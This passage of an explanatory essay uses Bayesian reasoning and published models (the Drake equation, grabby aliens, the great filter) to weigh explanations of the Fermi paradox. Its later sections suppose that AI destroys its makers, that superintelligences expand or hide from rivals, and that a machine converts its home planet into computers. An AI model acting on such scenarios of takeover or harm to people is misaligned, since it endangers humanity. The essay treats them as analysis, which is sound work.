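| Dismantled structures | Almost nothing about those abandoned more than about a million years ago | Collisions turn unattended swarms into dust and gas |

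## How strongly does the silence support the claim that advanced minds stop?

Surveys have found no confirmed stellar engineering. The view that advanced minds stop predicts this silence, but so do several other views.

### A worked comparison

Bayes' theorem lets us compare the explanations. We give each hypothesis a probability before looking at the sky (its prior), multiply it by the chance of silence if the hypothesis is true, and divide by the sum of these products across all the hypotheses. The numbers here are only illustrative.

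| Hypothesis | Prior | Chance of silence | Product | Probability after silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civilizations are rare | 0.50 | 1 | 0.5000 | 0.902 |
| They are common and all stop | 0.05 | 1 | 0.0500 | 0.090 |
| They are common and some expand visibly | 0.45 | 0.01 | 0.0045 | 0.008 |

Silence nearly rules out visible expanders, and the other two hypotheses gain probability in proportion to their priors. The probability of stopping rises from 5% to about 9%, but rarity is still ten times as probable. Better telescopes would not change that ratio. Even if they reduced the chance of silence in the last row to zero, the probability of stopping would rise only to 9.1%.

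The figure of 0.01 is a guess. *The Sustainability Solution to the Fermi Paradox* (2009) points out that if we cannot say whether we would probably observe extraterrestrials, failing to observe them is not a paradox.

The claim that advanced minds stop could be true even if the galaxy has never had any. Suppose we give a 10% prior to the claim that such minds would nearly always stop, whether they are rare or common. Half of that 10% is the second row of the table, and the other half is part of the first row. After we observe silence, the claim's probability rises to (0.05 + 0.05) / 0.5545, or about 18%.

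If *q* is the prior probability that civilizations are rare, silence multiplies the odds in favour of the claim by

1 / (*q* + 0.01 × (1 − *q*))

This factor is about 1.1 when *q* is 0.9, 2 when *q* is 0.5, and 50 when *q* is 0.01. Silence is therefore strong evidence of stopping only for someone who was already almost certain that civilizations are common, and even then it does not show that they stop for good reasons.

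### What else would leave the sky looking natural?

The formula assumes that civilizations, if common, either stop or expand visibly. They might instead perish before expanding, or expand unseen. Suppose we move 0.20 of the prior probability from visible expansion to the hypothesis that all civilizations perish early, and another 0.10 to the hypothesis that those that expand do so unseen. Both hypotheses also predict silence, so the silence now raises the probability of stopping only from 5% to 5.9%.

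Unseen expansion explains well why we see no activity around distant stars, but it explains less well why the Earth seems to have been left alone. *Some Thoughts on the Future of Technosignature Searches* (2026) notes that life has evolved here for billions of years without obvious interference. It argues that either technological civilizations have been very rare, or they were common and someone deliberately preserved this region, an idea known as the zoo hypothesis. Civilizations that all stopped at home would also have left the Earth alone, but this explanation allows no exceptions.

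Humanity's existence is only weak evidence against life being rare, because nobody can ask how rare life is on a planet without it. According to *Does the Actuality of Life Favor Many Actual Histories?* (2026), if life is rare enough, we should expect it to have started exactly once in any history of the universe that contains it. The paper adds that life's existence would still be surprising if there were only one actual history, but not if there were many.

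Humanity might also be among the first civilizations. About 80% of the Earth-like planets now in the Milky Way formed before the Earth, so humanity could be early only if evolution on most of them is taking much longer than it did here. Civilizations would then be rare now, even if they became common later.

Radio silence is much weaker evidence than the absence of expansion. Spahn and Teufl (2026), in *Revisiting the Fermi Paradox*, model planets that switch at random between having no life, primitive life, intelligent life and life capable of interstellar communication. To make contact, a civilization must be close enough to detect, and its signals must arrive during the roughly 65 years in which humans have been able to receive them. A civilization 100 light-years away would have had to transmit between 165 and 100 years ago.

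Across a wide range of assumptions, the median chance of contact by now is below 42%, even if habitable planets are plentiful. It is below 6% if other planets take about as long as Earth did to produce a civilization of this kind.

A calculation shows why the two kinds of silence differ. Spahn and Teufl's star density gives about 2.1 million stars within 500 light-years. Suppose one star in 100 has a habitable planet, and every such planet produces one civilization that transmits for 10,000 years at a random time in the last 10 billion years. The chance that a signal from any of them has reached us in the last 65 years is about 2%. But under the same assumptions, a galaxy of 100 billion stars would have produced a billion civilizations. If one in a million of them began a permanent expansion, there would have been 1,000 expansions.

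### How probable is it that civilizations are rare?

The Drake equation is the usual tool for estimating how many civilizations exist. It multiplies the rate of star formation by the share of stars with planets and the number of habitable planets per system. It then multiplies by the shares of these on which life, intelligence and detectable technology arise, and by how long such civilizations last.

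Nobody knows whether intelligent life arises on 1% of suitable planets or on one in a trillion trillion, but writers often choose a single value for factors like this. For example, Naudé (2023), in *Extraterrestrial Artificial Intelligence*, considers it extremely unlikely that humanity is alone, because even a share of 1% would mean billions of civilizations.

In *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (2018), Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord argue that such estimates hide this uncertainty. Suppose a galaxy has 10 billion habitable planets, and we think it equally likely that civilizations arise on one planet in a million or on one in 10¹⁵. The first possibility would give about 10,000 civilizations, and the second almost certainly none. The average is therefore about 5,000, even though there is about an even chance that the galaxy has none.

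Sandberg, Drexler and Ord give each factor in the Drake equation a range of values, draw a value at random from each range, multiply the values, and repeat the process many times. For the share of planets with life that develop intelligence, the range is 0.001 to 1, with each power of ten equally likely. The range for the origin of life covers dozens of powers of ten, because nobody knows how often the necessary chemistry occurs.

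The mean result is about 27 million detectable civilizations in the galaxy, but the median is 0.32. There is a 52% chance that the galaxy has fewer than one, and a 38% chance that the observable universe does.

These figures describe how many civilizations exist at one time, but a civilization that died long ago could still have filled the galaxy with probes. If one arose every 10,000 years and lasted 1,000, there would be only 0.1 at a time on average, yet a million would have arisen in 10 billion years. The distinction matters less than this example suggests, because the main uncertainty is about the origin of life. Even if every other factor has its most optimistic value, including how long civilizations last, there is a 41% chance that the galaxy has fewer than one civilization.

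With *q* at 0.41, silence multiplies the odds that advanced minds stop by about 2.4. A prior of 10% would rise to 21%.

Critics object that the result depends almost entirely on the enormous range used for how often life begins, which they consider poorly justified. If we base that range on published estimates, as with the other factors, the chance that humanity is alone in the observable universe falls to about 0.004%. But the chance that it is alone in the galaxy stays near 50%, and this figure matters most for whether anyone should have filled the Milky Way.

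Life appeared early on Earth, which suggests that it starts easily. One critic who assumed this, along with more habitable places in each system, reached a more optimistic estimate, with only a 6% chance that humanity is alone in the galaxy. With *q* at 0.06, silence would multiply the odds that advanced minds stop by about 14, raising a 10% prior to 62%. *The Log Log Prior for the Frequency of Extraterrestrial Intelligences* (2016) represents ignorance about very small probabilities differently and gives only an 18% chance that aliens exist anywhere in the observable universe, or between 1.4% and 47% under other assumptions.

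Life's early start may not show that life starts easily. The physicist Brandon Carter suggested in 1983 that evolution must pass several "hard steps", each usually taking much longer than a planet stays habitable. Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021) explain in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* that on the rare planets that complete all the steps in time, each hard step takes about equally long, however difficult it is.

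If burglars have an hour to open three safes by guessing the combinations, nearly all of them will fail. The few who succeed will spend an average of 15 minutes on each safe, whether it has a million possible combinations or a billion. Someone who met only successful burglars could not learn from their times how hard the safes were. Similarly, humans could exist only on a planet where evolution produced them in time, so they should expect to find that life began early there, even if life hardly ever begins.

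### Grabby aliens

Hard steps also make humanity look surprisingly early in the history of the universe. A planet's chance of passing *n* hard steps within a time *T* is proportional to *Tⁿ*. Hanson and colleagues use six as a middle estimate for *n*. With six steps, a planet that stays habitable ten times as long would be a million times as likely to produce a civilization, and some stars last about 2,000 times as long as the Sun.

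Most civilizations should therefore arise in the distant future. Hanson and colleagues calculate that more than 99% of advanced life should appear after today, unless there are fewer than three hard steps and no planet stays habitable for more than 50 billion years.

"If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness" explains why humanity appeared so early by proposing that some civilizations are "grabby", meaning that they expand at a common speed, visibly change the regions they control, and prevent civilizations like ours from arising there. Because grabby civilizations will eventually fill the universe, any civilization that arises independently has to do so before they reach its region. It will therefore always find itself in a region that nobody has taken over.

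This explains why the Milky Way looks untouched, but distant expansions might still be visible, depending on their speed. If an expansion begins a billion light-years away and its frontier moves at half the speed of light, people here can see it for a billion years before it arrives, ignoring the expansion of the universe. At 90% of the speed of light, they can see it for only about 110 million years. If grabby civilizations expand at more than about three-quarters of the speed of light, most observers who arise before the frontier reaches them will not see any.

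Hanson and colleagues estimate that grabby civilizations already control 40% to 50% of the universe's volume, and that humanity's descendants might meet one 200 million to 2 billion years from now. So civilizations that expand visibly can be common even though we see none.

This weakens the evidence in the table. If people like us arise only where expanders have not yet arrived, the chance of silence given visible expanders might be 0.5 instead of 0.01. The silence would then raise the probability of stopping from 5% to only 6.5%.

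The model also severely limits how many civilizations could have stopped. Suppose grabby civilizations develop from quiet ones, and quiet ones last a million years on average. We should then expect that even one other quiet civilization ever existed in our galaxy only if the chance that a quiet civilization becomes grabby is below about one in 10,000. We should expect one to exist in the galaxy now only if that chance is below about one in 10 million.

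By the same proportions, if the galaxy has had 1,000 quiet civilizations, only about one quiet civilization in 10 million can become grabby. This is stricter than the earlier single-galaxy limit of about 7 in 10,000 because expanders from other galaxies could also have reached us.

In *Kipping on Grabby Aliens* on Overcoming Bias, Hanson stresses that the paper considers many possible values for this chance without estimating which is correct. Even a very low value would not mean that civilizations choose to stop, since they could be quiet because they die out.

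Hanson and colleagues infer that grabby aliens exist from how early humanity appeared. They treat humanity as a typical member of the civilizations that arise independently, and its early date is not unusual if grabby civilizations prevent any later ones from arising. One objection is that we could instead treat ourselves as typical of all intelligent beings. If grabby civilizations will fill millions of galaxies with such beings, nearly all of them will live after the expansion, so the fact that we live before it counts against the model.

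Center on Long-Term Risk's *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model* repeats the analysis under several rules for reasoning about one's own place among observers, because there is no agreement on which is right. The model also assumes that expansion is visible. Ivliev argues that if most expansion is quiet, the absence of a visible frontier is much weaker evidence about whether anyone is expanding.

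### Could AI destroy civilizations before they expand?

Civilizations may instead die out before they can stop voluntarily. Hanson's "great filter" is whatever prevents nearly all dead matter from eventually becoming an expanding civilization. *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (2017) gives Bostrom's two conditions for a technology to be the filter: virtually all sufficiently advanced civilizations must discover it, and the discovery must almost always lead to disaster.

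The paper considers a civilization in which a million people could use biotechnology to destroy everyone, and each has a one-in-a-billion chance of doing so in any year. Half of such civilizations would end within about 700 years, and only one in 10²⁴ would last 56,000 years.

But the disaster has to come before the civilization launches any self-copying probes. If developing the probes took 500 years, about 61% of these civilizations would survive long enough to launch them. Development would have to take about 7,300 years for there to be an even chance that none of 1,000 civilizations survived to launch.

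In *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare* (2024), the astrophysicist Michael Garrett proposes a faster filter. He assumes that other civilizations arise in the Milky Way and develop AI, and later superintelligence, early in their technical history. According to Centauri Dreams' *Does Artificial Intelligence Explain the Fermi Question?* (2024), he suggests that AI may destroy almost all of them before they can settle other planets. They would then be detectable for only 100 to 200 years, so humans would have little chance of finding one.

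This explains why we hear no signals, but a superintelligence that outlived its makers could expand on its own. Garrett agrees that post-biological civilizations would be especially well suited to spreading through the galaxy, and he takes the absence of any sign of them as further evidence for a filter. Centauri Dreams objects that the machines themselves should be visible.

The objection is weaker if AI causes the disaster without becoming a superintelligence. A country that uses AI to control its weapons might start a nuclear war by accident. A machine might also kill the people who maintain its power supply before it can do that work itself. But a capable planner would have good reason to avoid this, so it is hard to see why nearly all such machines would make that mistake.

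Suppose one civilization has arisen in the galaxy every century for 10 billion years, and each has lasted 150 years. On average, 1.5 civilizations would exist at a time, but 100 million would have arisen in total. For at least an even chance that none of them left behind a machine that filled the galaxy, each one's chance of doing so must have been below about seven in a billion.

If the machines survived but all stayed at home, Garrett's filter explains what happened to their biological makers but not why the machines stopped. If the machines nearly always died with their makers, the silence is a warning about AI, not evidence that advanced minds choose to stop.

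### What would this mean for a machine built on Earth?

Suppose we learned that advanced minds had been common in the galaxy and had all stopped. Whether a superintelligence built on Earth would also stop depends on why they did.

Naudé applies the Copernican principle to AI, arguing that if its development on Earth is not special, we should expect similar machines elsewhere. Applied in the other direction, the principle suggests that if machines elsewhere stopped, ours probably would too. But ours might not share their reasons for stopping. If alien machines stopped because their builders gave them limited goals and made them object to using more matter, that is no evidence that a machine that wants as many mosaics as possible would stop. Nor might a machine with human values stop, if the alien machines did so because their makers valued a quiet life.

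It would be more reassuring if advanced minds stopped for a reason that applied to any machine, whatever its goals. For example, if self-copying probes were impossible to control, a superintelligence on Earth could discover this too and might stay at home. A moral truth would be reassuring only if it motivated the machine.

Ellery argues that if humans can develop self-copying machines, other civilizations should have done so too. The same reasoning applies to superintelligence. The easier it is for humans to build a superintelligence whose goal is to expand without limit, the harder it is to believe that thousands of civilizations existed and none built one.

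*Why did you write the ending in the way that you did?*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, predicts that a superintelligence would push its technology close to the limits of physics. In its scenario, the machine extracts hydrogen from stars for fuel and perhaps meets aliens after expanding for hundreds of millions of years. The supplement cites Hanson and colleagues on how distant those aliens might be, so it accepts that the nearby sky is quiet without concluding that superintelligences stop.

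A superintelligence on Earth might also respond to the silence itself. Naudé quotes an argument that even peaceful aliens should colonize their neighbourhood, because a hostile species might otherwise take it first. A superintelligence that expected such rivals might expand quickly to defend itself, or hide in case they were already watching. If it concluded that civilizations were rare, it would have less reason to expand or hide for protection, but many unclaimed stars would be available to it.

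Even if a machine on Earth eventually stopped, it might stop too late for humanity. An agent that turned its entire home planet into computers and then stopped would leave other stars untouched. Astronomers a few thousand light-years away, using present-day surveys, could not distinguish it from an agent that had stopped without harming anyone.
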